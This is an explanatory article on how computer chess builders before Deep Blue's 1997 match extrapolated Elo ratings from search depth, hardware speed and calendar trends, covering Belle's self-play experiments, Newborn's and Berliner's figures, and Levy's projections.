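# Computer chess rating extrapolations before Deep Blue's 1997 match

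## How chess strength and search depth are measured

Between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, people who built chess machines tried to forecast when one would play as well as the human world champion. They usually extrapolated. They measured how many rating points a program gained when it searched a little deeper or ran on a computer twice as fast, then calculated how much more speed it would need to reach the champion's rating. Two six-game matches between IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, and the world champion, Garry Kasparov, eventually tested these forecasts. Deep Blue lost the first 4–2 in 1996 and won the second 3½–2½ in May 1997.

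Much of the early evidence on how search depth affects strength came from Belle, a dedicated chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon designed and built at Bell Laboratories in 1977, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Kenneth Thompson* (2005). Thompson had copies of Belle play one another at different search depths and expressed the results in rating points.

### The Elo scale

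Arpad Elo, a physicist, devised the rating system that chess now uses. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, in 1970. The system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A win counts one point and a draw half a point, and a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's should score, per game,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

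Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.50. An advantage of 100 rating points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, and 200 points raises it to 0.76. At 600 points it is 0.97, so the weaker player should score about three points in a hundred games. Only the rating difference matters, so a 1700 player should do as well against a 1500 player as a 2700 player does against a 2500 player. The computer scientist Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that the US federation first used a normal curve, set so that a 200-point advantage gave an expected score of 0.75, and later switched to the formula above. The two curves differ little except in very one-sided pairings.

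Chess programmers mostly needed the formula in reverse. They had a match score and wanted the rating difference behind it. If p is the share of points won, then

d = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

A program that scores 15 points in 20 games has p = 0.75, so p/(1 − p) is 3 and the difference is 191 rating points. Adding this difference to the opponents' average rating gives the program's performance rating, the rating at which its expected score would equal its actual score. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990), Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues reported that their machine Deep Thought, a student-built predecessor of Deep Blue, scored 50 percent in 10 games against grandmasters and 86 percent in 14 games against international masters. The first result gives a performance rating equal to the grandmasters' average rating, and the second gives one about 310 points above the international masters'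 average.

Short matches measure rating differences imprecisely. In a 20-game match between equal players, the standard error is about 78 rating points if every game has a winner, and about 55 if half the games are drawn. The estimate is even less precise when the score is lopsided. Near an even result, an extra half point in 20 games moves the estimate by 17 rating points, but going from 19 points to 19½ moves it by about 125, and a perfect score gives no finite estimate.

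### Masters, grandmasters and the champion

Hsu and colleagues put the average tournament player at around 1500. According to Regan, the threshold for a master on the international scale is customarily 2200, and FIDE requires 2400 for the international master title and 2500 for grandmaster. Bobby Fischer's highest rating was 2785. Kasparov was the first player to pass 2800 and peaked at 2851, so 2800 was a reasonable "world champion" target for forecasters in the 1980s and 1990s.

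American forecasters often had their machines' ratings from the US federation, and these ratings did not match international ones. The two scales were aligned at first. In *Chess Life* in August 1962, in a passage reproduced in the forum thread *Great Chess Quotes*, Elo described linking them through US masters who played in both kinds of event, so that a given rating difference meant the same on each. Ratings in the two pools of players then drifted apart. A common rule of thumb put US ratings of the period about 100 points above international ones, but there was no exact conversion. Pribut (1995), in *rec.games.chess.computer FAQ*, gave a range of 50 to 250 points and passed on advice to add 180 to the Swedish ratings of commercial programs to get a US equivalent. The federation, now called US Chess (2025), still converts FIDE ratings before using them to start a new player's rating.

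The 100-point gap was large enough to change which title a machine's rating seemed to match. Deep Thought's US rating of 2552 looks like a grandmaster's, but subtracting 100 points gives about 2450, which is between the thresholds for international master and grandmaster.

*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), a study of chess engines written by AI coding agents, points out that a rating is calibrated only to the pool of players that produced it. An 1800 on an engine rating list is not equivalent to an 1800 from human tournaments, even though both use the same unit. Similarly, a self-play experiment, in which copies of one program play each other at different depths or speeds, measures the difference in strength between those copies. It does not show whether the deeper-searching copy would gain as much against people.

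### How a chess program searches

A chess program chooses its move by generating possible continuations and comparing the positions they lead to. Search depth is measured in plies. A ply is one move by one side, so a search of eight plies covers four moves for each player. In *Searching for Chess*, Marsland (1987) credits Arthur Samuel with introducing the word in a paper on machine learning.

At the end of each line, the program applies its evaluation function, a formula that turns the position into a number. Material counts most. Regan gives typical values of 100 for a pawn, 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen. Smaller terms cover factors such as king safety, piece mobility and pawn structure. A side that has won a knight for a pawn might stand at about +220 before these adjustments. Most of a program's chess knowledge is in this formula,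 and Deep Thought's version had about 120 adjustable parameters.

The program then works backwards from these numbers by the minimax rule, under which each side picks the move that is best for itself. Suppose White can play A or B, and the program searches two plies. After A, Black has three replies, leading to positions worth −1, +3 and +5 to White. After B, Black has two replies, leading to positions worth +1 and +2. Black will choose the reply with the lowest value, so A is worth −1 and B is worth +1. White should play B, even though only A can lead to the position worth +5.

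A full minimax search soon becomes impossible as depth increases. Marsland gives an average of about 35 legal moves per position, which makes over two trillion (35⁸) possible sequences of eight moves, counting each side's moves separately. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of that work without changing the result. In the example, suppose the program examines B first and finds that it is worth +1. If the first reply it tries to A scores −1, Black can hold White to −1 or less after A. A is therefore worse than B, and the program can skip the other two replies.

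How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it always tries the best move first, an eight-ply search with 35 moves per position needs to examine only about three million end positions. At 750,000 positions a second, Deep Thought's speed from August 1988, this would take four seconds, while the full tree would take about five weeks.

In this ideal case, each extra ply multiplies the number of end positions by an average of 5.9, the square root of 35, though the growth alternates between large and small steps. Programmers call this average the effective branching factor. It is how many times more work a program must do to search one ply deeper. Nearly all programs search to one ply, then two, then three, so programmers can measure the factor directly from the ratio between successive rounds. Hsu and colleagues put it at six with alpha-beta pruning, and Regan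 also puts it at about six. Programs of the 1980s generally fell between five and six.

Searching to a fixed depth can cause serious errors, as Hsu and colleagues illustrate with an exchange of pieces. A program searching exactly eight plies finds a line that wins a knight for a pawn on the eighth. The opponent would win the knight back on the ninth and remain a pawn ahead, but the program does not search that far, so it chooses a line that loses a pawn. Programmers call this the horizon effect. The standard remedy, quiescence search, follows captures beyond the normal depth until the position is stable enough to evaluate.

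Other search extensions follow selected lines more deeply. Deep Thought's "singular extension" searched further wherever one side had only one good reply, as often happens when a piece is trapped or a king is under attack. In one game it let the machine announce mate within 19 moves. Extensions make depth harder to compare between programs, because "eight plies" normally means the depth searched on every line, and two eight-ply programs may follow forcing lines to very different depths.

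### From speed to rating points

Some experimenters measured the gain per ply, the rating points a program gains from searching one ply deeper. Others measured the gain per doubling, the points it gains when its hardware becomes twice as fast. One measure can be converted to the other using the effective branching factor, the factor by which search time grows with each additional ply.

Call the factor b. Each extra ply multiplies the work by b, so n extra plies multiply it by b^n. A machine S times as fast can do S times the work in the same thinking time, and the extra depth it can afford is the n for which b^n = S:

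extra plies = log(S) / log(b)

With b = 5.5, a tenfold speed-up buys 1.35 plies and a thousandfold speed-up buys just over four. Setting S = 2 shows that one doubling buys 1/log2(b) of a ply. Turned round, one ply costs log2(b) doublings, and therefore

gain per ply = gain per doubling × log2(b)

For b = 5.5 the multiplier is 2.46, so a gain of 100 points per doubling, the rule of thumb in Thompson's day, equals 246 points per ply. Writers of the period rounded this to 250. The multiplier changes little over the usual range of b. The gain is 232 points per ply for b = 5 and 258 for b = 6.

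Published figures need converting to a common unit because they can otherwise look more alike than they are. Hsu and colleagues wrote that each additional ply had added about 200 points. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) quotes a planning figure from the Deep Blue team of 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed.

| Figure as stated | Points per doubling | Points per ply (b = 5.5) | Points per tenfold speed-up |
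|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per doubling | 100 | 246 | 332 |
| 200 per ply | 81 | 200 | 270 |
| 200 per tenfold speed-up | 60 | 148 | 200 |

Forecasts of large rating gains depend considerably on the assumed gain per doubling of speed and on the rating scale used. To rise 600 points, from 2200 to 2800, a program that gains 100 points per doubling needs six doublings, or 64 times the speed. A program that gains 60 points per doubling needs ten, or about a thousand times the speed. If computers double in speed every two years, the first program reaches 2800 in 12 years and the second in 20. Mistaking a US rating for an international one introduces an error of about 100 points, equivalent to one doubling for the first program and nearly two for the second.

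Both calculations are constant-gain projections, which assume that the measured gain stays the same at higher ratings, whereas a reduced-gain projection assumes that it shrinks. Converting a gain per doubling into a gain per ply at a given strength does not show whether a master-level program gains as much from another ply as a weaker one did. The conversion also depends on the programs of its time. According to Regan, later pruning methods brought the effective branching factor below two, so an extra ply in a modern program requires less than one doubling.

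If each extra ply of search adds the same number of rating points, the forecast rating rises in a straight line. Computer speed grows exponentially over time, but the work of searching also grows exponentially with depth, so programs gain a steady number of plies, and therefore rating points, per year. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) explains the roughly linear rise of chess programs this way, using 200 points per ply.

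Such a projection could be compared with the world champion's rating only because people and machines were rated on the same scale. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had remarked in 1950 that play against a human opponent would give "a clear measure of the machine's ability", and the Elo system made that measure numerical. Programs earned ratings by playing rated opponents in ordinary tournaments. But they played few games against the strongest humans. Regan counts at most a dozen under standard tournament conditions for any major version of a machine, so designers had to estimate its strength before they could test it at the top level. They could take the difference between the machine's published rating and the champion's, convert it into doublings or plies, and compare the result with the hardware they expected to have.

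## Games between copies of Belle searching to different depths

Belle did most of its chess calculation in purpose-built circuits instead of software. Thompson and Condon connected this hardware to a minicomputer. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, by 1980 it had circuits for generating moves and evaluating positions, and it examined 160,000 positions a second. Hsu and colleagues give lower speeds, 100,000 and 120,000 positions a second, for the two leading machines of the mid-1980s. At the 1982 North American championship, the $17,000 Belle beat Cray Blitz, which ran on a $10 million supercomputer. Belle's US rating passed 2200 in 1983, and Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, calls it the first program to reach national master level.

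Belle searched about eight plies in tournament games, and Thompson used it to measure how much each extra ply added to playing strength. Comparing existing programs gave only a rough estimate. The computer scientist Monroe Newborn had done this in 1978 and suggested a gain of 100 rating points per doubling of speed, but faster programs also differed from slower ones in their evaluation functions, openings and past opponents. Two copies of Belle shared all of these, so if the copy searching one ply deeper won most of the games, the reason was either the extra ply or luck.

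Fixing the depth also removed the effect of time limits from the comparison. A program playing to a time limit searches deeper as pieces leave the board, because it has fewer moves to consider, whereas an eight-ply copy stayed at a nominal eight plies all game. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, points out that "fixed depth" is ambiguous. It can mean that every line stops at the same ply, but more often it means that only the main search stops there, while quiescence search and extensions continue. An extra ply need not add the same playing strength in both cases.

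### Each depth against the next

Thompson published the first experiment in 1982. Copies of Belle whose search depths differed by one ply played 20-game matches, from four plies against three up to eight against seven. Newborn's description in his 1997 book on Deep Blue could be read as including a match between nine and eight plies, but Heinz counts 100 games, or five matches.

The table uses the Elo formula to convert each score into a rating difference. The last column gives a 95 percent confidence range, calculated from the standard error that Heinz uses for self-play matches.

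| Match | Deeper copy's points out of 20 | Deeper copy's rating | Gain for the extra ply | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 plies v 3 | 16 | 1332 | 241 | 89 to 639 |
| 5 plies v 4 | 14½ | 1500 | 168 | 20 to 426 |
| 6 plies v 5 | 15½ | 1714 | 215 | 65 to 543 |
| 7 plies v 6 | 17½ | 2052 | 338 | 173 upward |
| 8 plies v 7 | 16½ | 2320 | 269 | 114 to 827 |

In the first match the three-ply copy scored 4 points out of 20. The deeper copy scored 80 percent, four times its opponent's share, so the rating difference is 400 × log10(4), or 241 points. The four-ply copy did a little better against the five-ply copy, scoring 5½ points, which gives a difference of 168. Adding the differences put the three-ply copy at 1091 and the eight-ply copy at 2320, an average gain of 246 points per ply. That is almost exactly what Newborn's 100 points per doubling predicts for an effective branching factor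 of 5.5. The gain did not shrink with depth, and the two largest gains came from the seventh and eighth plies.

The ranges in the last column come from the standard error of a score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of points won and n is the number of games. For 16 points out of 20, the standard error is 0.089, or 1.8 points over the match. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score puts the true scoring rate between 62 and 98 percent, which corresponds to a rating difference of 89 to 639 points. For a score of 14½, the rating difference is 20 to 426 points.

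Heinz adds that the formula is accurate only when both sides score more than four points. Three of the five matches don't meet that condition, so their real uncertainty is larger than the table shows. Draws have the opposite effect, making the formula overstate the uncertainty because it counts two draws as a win and a loss.

The fall from 241 points to 168 between the first two matches is almost no evidence that the gain depends on depth, because the difference of 73 points has a standard error of about 130. The average over all five matches is more precise, with a standard error of about 45 points, which puts the gain between about 160 and 330 points per ply. An extra ply clearly made Belle much stronger, but 100 games were too few to distinguish a gain of 200 points from one of 250.

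For years, people underestimated how many games such experiments need. In *Suggested chess experiment*, Arsenault (1999) proposed much the same design on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups, and guessed that 16 games per match would give 95 percent confidence. Heinz answered that measuring a difference in strength takes 500 to 1,000 games. He wrote that even a score of 70 to 75 percent over 20 games barely shows which player is stronger.

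### Every depth against every other

Condon and Thompson published a larger experiment in 1983. Six copies of Belle, each searching to a different depth from four to nine plies, played 20 games against each of the others, for a total of 300 games. Each row below shows one copy's points against the copies named at the top, followed by the rating fitted to the results.

| Depth | v 4 | v 5 | v 6 | v 7 | v 8 | v 9 | Fitted rating | Gain over previous depth |
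|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 5 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1235 | – |
| 5 | 15 | – | 3½ | 3 | ½ | 0 | 1570 | 335 |
| 6 | 19½ | 16½ | – | 4 | 1½ | 1½ | 1826 | 256 |
| 7 | 20 | 17 | 16 | – | 5 | 4 | 2031 | 205 |
| 8 | 20 | 19½ | 18½ | 15 | – | 5½ | 2208 | 177 |
| 9 | 20 | 20 | 18½ | 16 | 14½ | – | 2328 | 120 |

The gain per ply falls at every step. It starts above Newborn's figure of 250 points, roughly matches that figure between five and six plies, and is less than half of that figure between eight and nine. With a branching factor of 5.5, a gain of 120 points per ply is 49 points per doubling of speed. This was the first evidence of diminishing returns, meaning that the gain per ply shrinks as the program gets stronger.

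The decline is much less clear in the matches between neighbouring depths, where the deeper copy scored 15, 16½, 16, 15 and 14½ points. The best and worst scores differ by only two points, about what chance alone would produce in a single match. Four of these pairings were also played in the 1982 experiment. Combining the two experiments gives 40 games per pairing and rating gains of about 180, 241, 285 and 228 points for the fifth to eighth plies, with no downward trend. Only the match between nine and eight plies, which Thompson and Condon ran once, gave a lower gain, 168 points.

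The fitted ratings fall more steadily because they also use results between copies several plies apart. Against the copies searching six plies or more, the five-ply copy scored 7 points out of 80 and the four-ply copy scored half a point. These results suggest a much larger gap between the four- and five-ply copies than the 191 rating points implied by their own match. For the eight- and nine-ply copies, results against other opponents suggest a smaller gap than their own match does. Against the five-, six- and seven-ply copies, the eight-ply copy scored 53 points out of 60 and the nine-ply copy scored 54½, so the ninth ply added almost nothing against these opponents.

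Indirect results of this kind are legitimate evidence because the Elo system assumes that a rating predicts scores against every opponent, but they are fragile because they come from very lopsided matches. The eight-ply copy already won 92 percent of the points against the six-ply copy, which left little room for a higher score, and the nine-ply copy also won 92 percent.

To test whether self-play results were consistent with a constant gain from each extra ply, Heinz calculated the range of true scoring rates compatible with each match and checked whether any single rate fell within every range. Any rate from 73 to 92 percent fits all five matches of 1982, and any rate from 66 to 92 percent fits the five 1983 matches between versions one ply apart. The 1983 range corresponds to a constant gain of between about 115 and 425 rating points per ply. Heinz concluded that the 1983 results showed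 a slight hint of diminishing returns but were not statistically significant.

### Why accounts of the experiments disagree

Later writers quote both 200 and 250 points per ply for the work of this period, partly because 250 began as a conversion of Newborn's 100 points per doubling. The 1982 experiment then produced an average of 246, which seemed to confirm that figure. Heinz gives an average of 217 for the 1983 experiment. He describes the two experiments together as showing roughly 200 points per ply, which is also the figure Hsu and colleagues use.

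The average gain per ply also depends on which plies are included. In the 1983 ratings, it is 296 points between four and six plies and 167 between six and nine. A forecaster estimating what faster hardware would do for a machine already searching eight plies had more reason to use the lower figure, though it was uncertain, because the higher one came mostly from copies that played far below master strength.

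Accounts also differ on where the rating gains start to shrink. Condon and Thompson wrote that Newborn's relation held from four to six plies and that ratings grew more slowly after that. Heinz also puts the first hint of diminishing returns at six plies. Newborn placed the drop at ratings above 2000. These accounts nearly agree, because the six-ply copy had a fitted rating of 1826 and the seven-ply copy 2031. Each writer looked for the point where the gain fell below about 250 points. The decline began with the second added ply if each gain is compared with Belle's own earlier gains.

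The dates are uncertain too. Newborn placed both experiments in the late 1970s, while Thompson remembered the work as belonging to the early 1980s.

Condon and Thompson wrote, "Any major conclusions about the experiment we leave up to the reader", and then made a few observations. In his 2005 oral history for the Computer History Museum, Thompson called the curve "asymptotic", meaning that it would level off towards some limit. But he added that Belle had been "in the high rise part of the asymptote", so one could not really tell where the levelling would begin. He remembered the gain as 100 points per doubling, which fits the 1982 average and the 1983 results at lower depths much better than it fits the ninth ply. He described his estimate that 12 or 13 plies would be enough for world-class play as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

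The curve has to level off eventually, since no program can do better than perfect play. Newborn made this point in 1997 and said the open question was how fast the curve would approach that limit.

### The "brick wall" of 1981

People were already talking about a limit before either paper appeared. In *John McCarthy and computer chess*, posted to the Usenet group net.chess on 25 November 1981, mclure (1981) described a dinner conversation with McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research who had supervised an early Stanford chess program. McCarthy had lost enthusiasm for computer chess as programs came to rely on brute force, the exhaustive search of every line to a fixed depth. In the same post, mclure reported that brute force might have hit a "brick wall (according to Thompson)". Belle and Cray Blitz, which searched seven or eight plies in the middlegame, were "just barely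 masters", mclure wrote, and might not remain so once masters began to study their games.

According to the post, Thompson expected a computer world champion in 25 to 30 years, between 2006 and 2011. The post's writer estimated 25 to 40 years and expected the winning machine to combine deep search with a database of tens or hundreds of thousands of chess patterns, which it would use to discard unpromising lines.

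This is a second-hand account of Thompson's opinion, and it does not mention the self-play games. Still, a designer in his position understandably could have come to think this way. Belle already searched eight plies, and searching nine would have required hardware about five and a half times as fast for a gain of 120 points on the 1983 ratings. Progress that required so much extra speed might well have seemed close to a limit, even though the games had not shown that one existed.

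A month later Jim Gillogly, who had written a program called TECH for his doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon, discussed a different limit, how deep a program could search. In Gillogly (1981), *Re: Limitations of brute-force programs*, he recalled calculating that TECH could reach about 13 plies at most, with some 400,000 processors working in parallel. Adding more would have run into delays set by the speed of light. He thought this was consistent with a limit of 11 plies that he attributed to Thompson, because Belle did more work on each final position. Gillogly had no good estimate of the rating a program would reach at that depth, though he believed it would find tactical ideas "deep enough to look like strategies".

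His own measurements showed no flattening. TECH played at class D level, roughly 1200 to 1400 on the US scale, and gained another 80 points for each half hour added to a two-hour time limit. Going from 120 minutes to 150 is only about a third of a doubling, so the first half hour implies nearly 250 points per doubling, two and a half times Newborn's figure. The next half hour implies about 300. These gains are hard to reconcile even with the first step of the 1983 experiment, where 335 points for a full ply comes to 136 per doubling.

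Gillogly presumed that the increase would start "topping out a few rating classes farther up". Three classes above D is class A (1800 to 2000), and Belle's fitted gains dropped below 250 points at about that level. He evidently had not seen the data, since he ended by asking where Thompson's rating equations were recorded.

### Limits of the design

In these experiments, Belle played only copies of itself. A copy searching eight plies sees nearly everything that a seven-ply copy sees, and one ply more. It wins by exploiting the errors that the shallower copy makes, and it never faces an opponent that evaluates positions differently. Human players overlook different things, and they can prepare for a machine's habits, as the masters in the 1981 post were expected to do. Thompson said in the oral history that a programmer could also "squeeze rating points out" by studying opponents and preparing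 openings and traps, but he had preferred to let Belle play solid chess. Such preparation could not help one copy of Belle against another.

Self-play games give only rating differences, so researchers have to choose a starting rating. The copy searching to a nominal depth of eight plies was rated 2320 in one experiment and 2208 in the other. Hsu's slide talk about Deep Blue's chips, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, still charted "Belle at 4" through "Belle at 8" on an axis labelled as FIDE ratings, alongside Deep Thought and Kasparov. Heinz noted in 2000 that researchers had still not settled how self-play rating differences compared in size with ordinary ones.

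Both copies used the same evaluation function, so the games isolated the effect of depth well. This also meant they could not show what better chess knowledge would have added, or whether a program with more knowledge would gain more or less from an additional ply. The results come from one program with one set of extensions, and other researchers could not repeat the experiments because they did not have Belle's hardware.

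The most serious gap for forecasters was the lack of games beyond nine plies. According to Newborn, Thompson stopped there because deeper games took too long. If an eight-ply search took one minute and the branching factor were 5.5, a ten-ply search would take half an hour. A ten-ply copy would then spend 30 hours searching in a 60-move game, and a 20-game match would take 25 days.

The 300 games were compatible with three very different continuations of the curve past nine plies. If Belle kept gaining 217 points per ply, adding 410 points to the nine-ply copy's rating would take just under two more plies and a machine about 25 times as fast. If each further ply added 120 points, the same improvement would take a machine about 340 times as fast. If the gains kept shrinking by an average of 23 percent per ply, as they had between four and nine plies, Belle could never gain more than 410 points,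 however deeply it searched, and its rating would level off at about 2740.

In 1985 Newborn used a method that required less computation than self-play and allowed slightly deeper searches. He had Belle search 447 positions from real games to 11 plies and recorded how often each new ply changed its choice of move. An extra ply that leaves the choice unchanged cannot improve the program's play in that position, so the frequency of changes should be related to the value of depth. Heinz reports that Newborn's data correlated closely with the self-play results. However, the method assumes that the move found at greater depth is better, and it does not measure how many rating points a change of move is worth.

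## Ratings of successive machines plotted against speed and year

Most forecasters relied on the ratings that successive machines had earned against people. They plotted each machine's rating against its search depth, its speed or the year, drew a line through the points and extended it to the champion's rating. This evidence is observational, since software, budgets and opponents changed along with the hardware, whereas only the search depth changed in Belle's games against itself. But the ratings came from games against humans, which is what the forecasts were about.

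### Six machines, 1967 to 1990

The series usually starts with MacHack VI, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a PDP-6 computer. The program evaluated about 10 positions a second, according to *MacHack Attack*. Accounts of its rating vary. Chess for All Ages (2017) quotes the US federation's 1967 lists, with MacHack V at 1338 and, later that year, MacHack VI at 1493. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives 1400. Greenblatt recalled 1523, according to Jonathan Schaeffer's history of early computer chess for ChessBase. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who led the development of the later machine Hitech, put it at about 1440 in *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988).

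These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the 1493 rating, which was provisional and based on 10 to 24 games. Against evenly matched opponents, that many games give a standard error of roughly 70 to 110 points.

In the 1970s the strongest program was usually Chess, which David Slate and Larry Atkin developed at Northwestern University and ran on a succession of Control Data computers. Early versions of its 4.x series played at about 1600, and Chess 4.6 reached about 1900 on the much faster Cyber 176. Belle and Cray Blitz came next, and then Hitech, a Carnegie Mellon machine that generated moves on 64 chips, one for each square of the board. A separate group of students at the same university built Deep Thought.

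The table gives a source for each figure. The year of the Chess 4.6 entry comes from Marsland (1990), *A Short History of Computer Chess*, which describes that version winning the 1977 world computer championship on the Cyber 176.

| Machine | Year | US rating | Positions per second | Depth in plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacHack VI | 1967, Berliner | about 1440, Berliner | 10, *MacHack Attack* | – |
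| Chess 4.6 | 1977, Marsland | about 1900, Berliner | – | – |
| Later Chess 4.x | 1979, Hsu and colleagues | above 2000, Hsu and colleagues | – | – |
| Belle | 1983, Hsu and colleagues | 2203, Berliner | 160,000, Computer History Museum | 8, Thompson's oral history |
| Cray Blitz | 1981, mclure | about 2200, mclure | 100,000 by 1986, Hsu and colleagues | 7 to 8, mclure |
| Hitech | 1988, Berliner | 2405, Berliner | 120,000, Hsu and colleagues | – |
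| Deep Thought | 1990, Hsu and colleagues | 2552, Hsu and colleagues | 750,000, Hsu and colleagues | 10 to 11, calculated from Hsu and colleagues |

The Cray Blitz rating is the least certain because it is estimated only from mclure's 1981 description of the program as barely a master. Cray Blitz began winning the computer tournaments in 1983, but Berliner wrote that it never rated highly on the human scale.

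Search depth is also hard to compare. MacHack VI used rules of thumb to discard most moves, so its depth is not equivalent to that of a program that searched every move. Deep Thought's depth can be inferred from the plans for its successor. Hsu and colleagues expected a machine examining a billion positions a second, about 1,300 times as fast as Deep Thought, to search 14 or 15 plies in most cases. If each ply takes six times the work, that extra speed adds four plies, so Deep Thought would have searched 10 or 11.

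### Rating against depth and speed

Hsu and colleagues write that programmers moved towards fast hardware because ratings were found in the 1970s to rise almost linearly with search depth, by about 200 points for each extra ply. If each extra ply takes six times the work, a gain of 600 points would require three more plies, and so a machine 216 times as fast.

People still used the rule for quick estimates in the 1990s. In a newsgroup discussion that began with Phelps and Whitley (1993), *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, one participant wondered whether a commercial program on a new 100 MHz Pentium might beat Kasparov. Richard Title replied that the Pentium would be about four times as fast as the processor it replaced, worth less than one ply, so a 2400 program would reach 2600 at best. With an effective branching factor of 5.5, a fourfold speedup adds 0.8 of a ply, or about 160 points.

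Newborn stated the relationship in terms of speed, as 100 points per doubling. He gave this figure in 1978, put it forward again as a hypothesis in 1985, and was still using it in a 2011 book, according to JayRod's forum post *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. At that rate, a 600-point gain requires a 64-fold speed-up, less than a third of what the 200-point rule requires.

In his 1997 book, Newborn plotted ratings against the number of positions searched. Moravec (1998) later made a similar plot against processing power in *ROBOT*. Newborn's curve was almost a straight line up to a rating of about 2500, but Belle's self-play ratings had started to fall below a straight line at around 2000. Robinson (1995) nevertheless called the relationship between speed and strength "well-understood for ratings below 2500".

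A much larger self-play experiment later cast doubt on the straight line. For *The Technology Curve Revisited*, Szabo and Szabo (1988) connected two Atari ST home computers and had copies of the program TechMate play 6,882 games at different time settings. Varying the time measures the gain per doubling directly, without assuming a branching factor. They combined the results with Belle's and fitted what they called a technology curve, which showed the advantage of better technology falling rapidly as machines and algorithms became more powerful.

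Chance is a less plausible explanation for these results than for those of Belle's 20-game matches. If the games had been divided evenly among ten pairings of similar strength, each rating difference would have had a standard error of about 13 points, compared with 78 for a 20-game match. But an Atari ST was far slower than Belle, so the upper end of the curve still depended heavily on Belle's few hundred games. These games, like Belle's, were also between copies of one program.

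Fitting a speed curve to the machines in the table gives inconsistent results:

- Between MacHack VI and Belle, speed rose 16,000-fold, or 14 doublings, and the rating rose by 763 points. That is about 55 points per doubling, only a little over half of Newborn's figure.
- Between Belle and Deep Thought, speed rose 4.7-fold, or 2.2 doublings, and the rating rose by 349 points. That is about 157 points per doubling.
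- Hitech examined a quarter fewer positions per second than Belle, but its rating was 202 points higher.

The first figure is low partly because MacHack VI chose its few positions carefully. Belle searched every line, so many of its 160,000 positions a second came from moves a good player would never consider. The figure for Deep Thought is probably high because of better software, including the singular extensions that Belle lacked. Neither figure is a good estimate of what Belle would have gained from faster circuits alone.

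### Rating against the calendar

The other common plot showed ratings against year alone. One of the best-known examples is *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986), by the international master David Levy. Phelps and Whitley, summarising a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn, report that he extended the trend in program ratings from 1967 to 1985 and projected a machine of world-champion level in 1994. Levy's personal forecast, three years later, was much more cautious.

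A similar projection needs only two ratings from the table. MacHack VI was rated about 1440 in 1967 and Belle about 2200 in 1983, a gain of 760 points in 16 years, or 47.5 points a year. Extended at that rate from the start of 1983, the line reaches 2700 in mid-1993, 2800 in the second half of 1995 and 2900 in late 1997.

Each 100-point change in the target rating moves the projected date by about two years. The date also depends on MacHack VI's uncertain rating, because a higher starting point makes the line less steep. The dates below are in years and tenths of a year.

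| Champion's rating | MacHack VI at 1400 | MacHack VI at 1440 | MacHack VI at 1523 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 1993.0 | 1993.5 | 1994.8 |
| 2800 | 1995.0 | 1995.6 | 1997.2 |
| 2900 | 1997.0 | 1997.7 | 1999.5 |

When Levy wrote, it was reasonable to put champion level anywhere in the 2700s. Fischer had peaked at 2785, and The Spectator (1986) reported that Anatoly Karpov had twice reached a personal best of 2725 before 1983. The two-point line passes 2720 in 1994, so Levy's date is roughly when the line reaches Karpov's peak rating.

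However, those are international ratings, and the machines' ratings came from the US federation. Adding the usual 100 points turns Karpov's 2725 into about 2825, which the line reaches in early 1996. Kasparov later passed 2800, equivalent to about 2900 in the US. In 1990, Hsu and colleagues described a rating of 3400 as 500 points above his record, which implies nearly the same figure. If the aim was to match Kasparov, 2900 was the better target, and the line reaches it in late 1997.

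Berliner made a similar calculation in 1988. Ratings had risen 965 points in about 22 years, from MacHack VI's 1440 to Hitech's 2405, and he rounded the rate to 45 points a year. He wrote that other analysts had arrived at the same figure. He predicted that a computer would be world champion by 1998 if the rate held. Hitech's rating would have reached about 2855 by then at that rate, so his date is consistent with a target between 2800 and 2900.

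The calendar line predicted the next few years well. Extended from 1967 and 1983, it gives 2556 for mid-1990, and Deep Thought's rating that summer was 2552. It was a little high for mid-1988, at about 2460 against Hitech's 2405. It also fits the Northwestern program, giving 1915 for 1977 and 2010 for 1979, but a large error was unlikely there because the program's ratings fall between those at the two ends of the line. The close match in 1990 was partly luck, since neither of the end ratings was accurate to within 50 points.

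Ratings kept rising at a similar pace long afterwards. In Schaeffer's history for ChessBase, the best programs rose from about 1400 in 1970 to almost 4000 fifty years later, an average of 52 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the Swedish rating list for commercial programs and found roughly linear progress from 1984 to 2018. The largest departure from that trend was a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of normal progress. These later ratings come mainly from games between programs, so they cannot show that the gains against humans were equally steady.

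### Separating hardware from everything else

The difference between the two kinds of plot is easier to see with some algebra. Suppose that doubling the speed of an unchanged program adds g points, that hardware doubles in speed h times a year, and that everything else, mainly software, adds s points a year. Then

slope against the calendar = g × h + s

slope against doublings of speed = g + s / h

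The calendar slope is the yearly gain from all causes. The speed slope is meant to measure g, but it is too high by s/h because software gains are counted as hardware gains.

Suppose hardware speed doubles every two years, so h is 0.5, and each doubling is worth 60 points. If software adds 20 points a year, ratings rise by 50 points a year, close to the historical trend. The speed plot then shows 100 points per doubling, the same as Newborn's figure. If a team builds a machine a thousand times as fast without changing the program, the speed curve predicts a gain of about 1,000 points, but the true gain is 600. These inputs are invented, but they show that a curve can fit every past machine and still be badly wrong about the next one.

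Software improvements may also explain why Newborn's curve stayed straight to 2500 while the self-play curves flattened. If the gain from speed shrank, those improvements could have offset the decline in a plot of successive machines, but not in games between copies of a single program.
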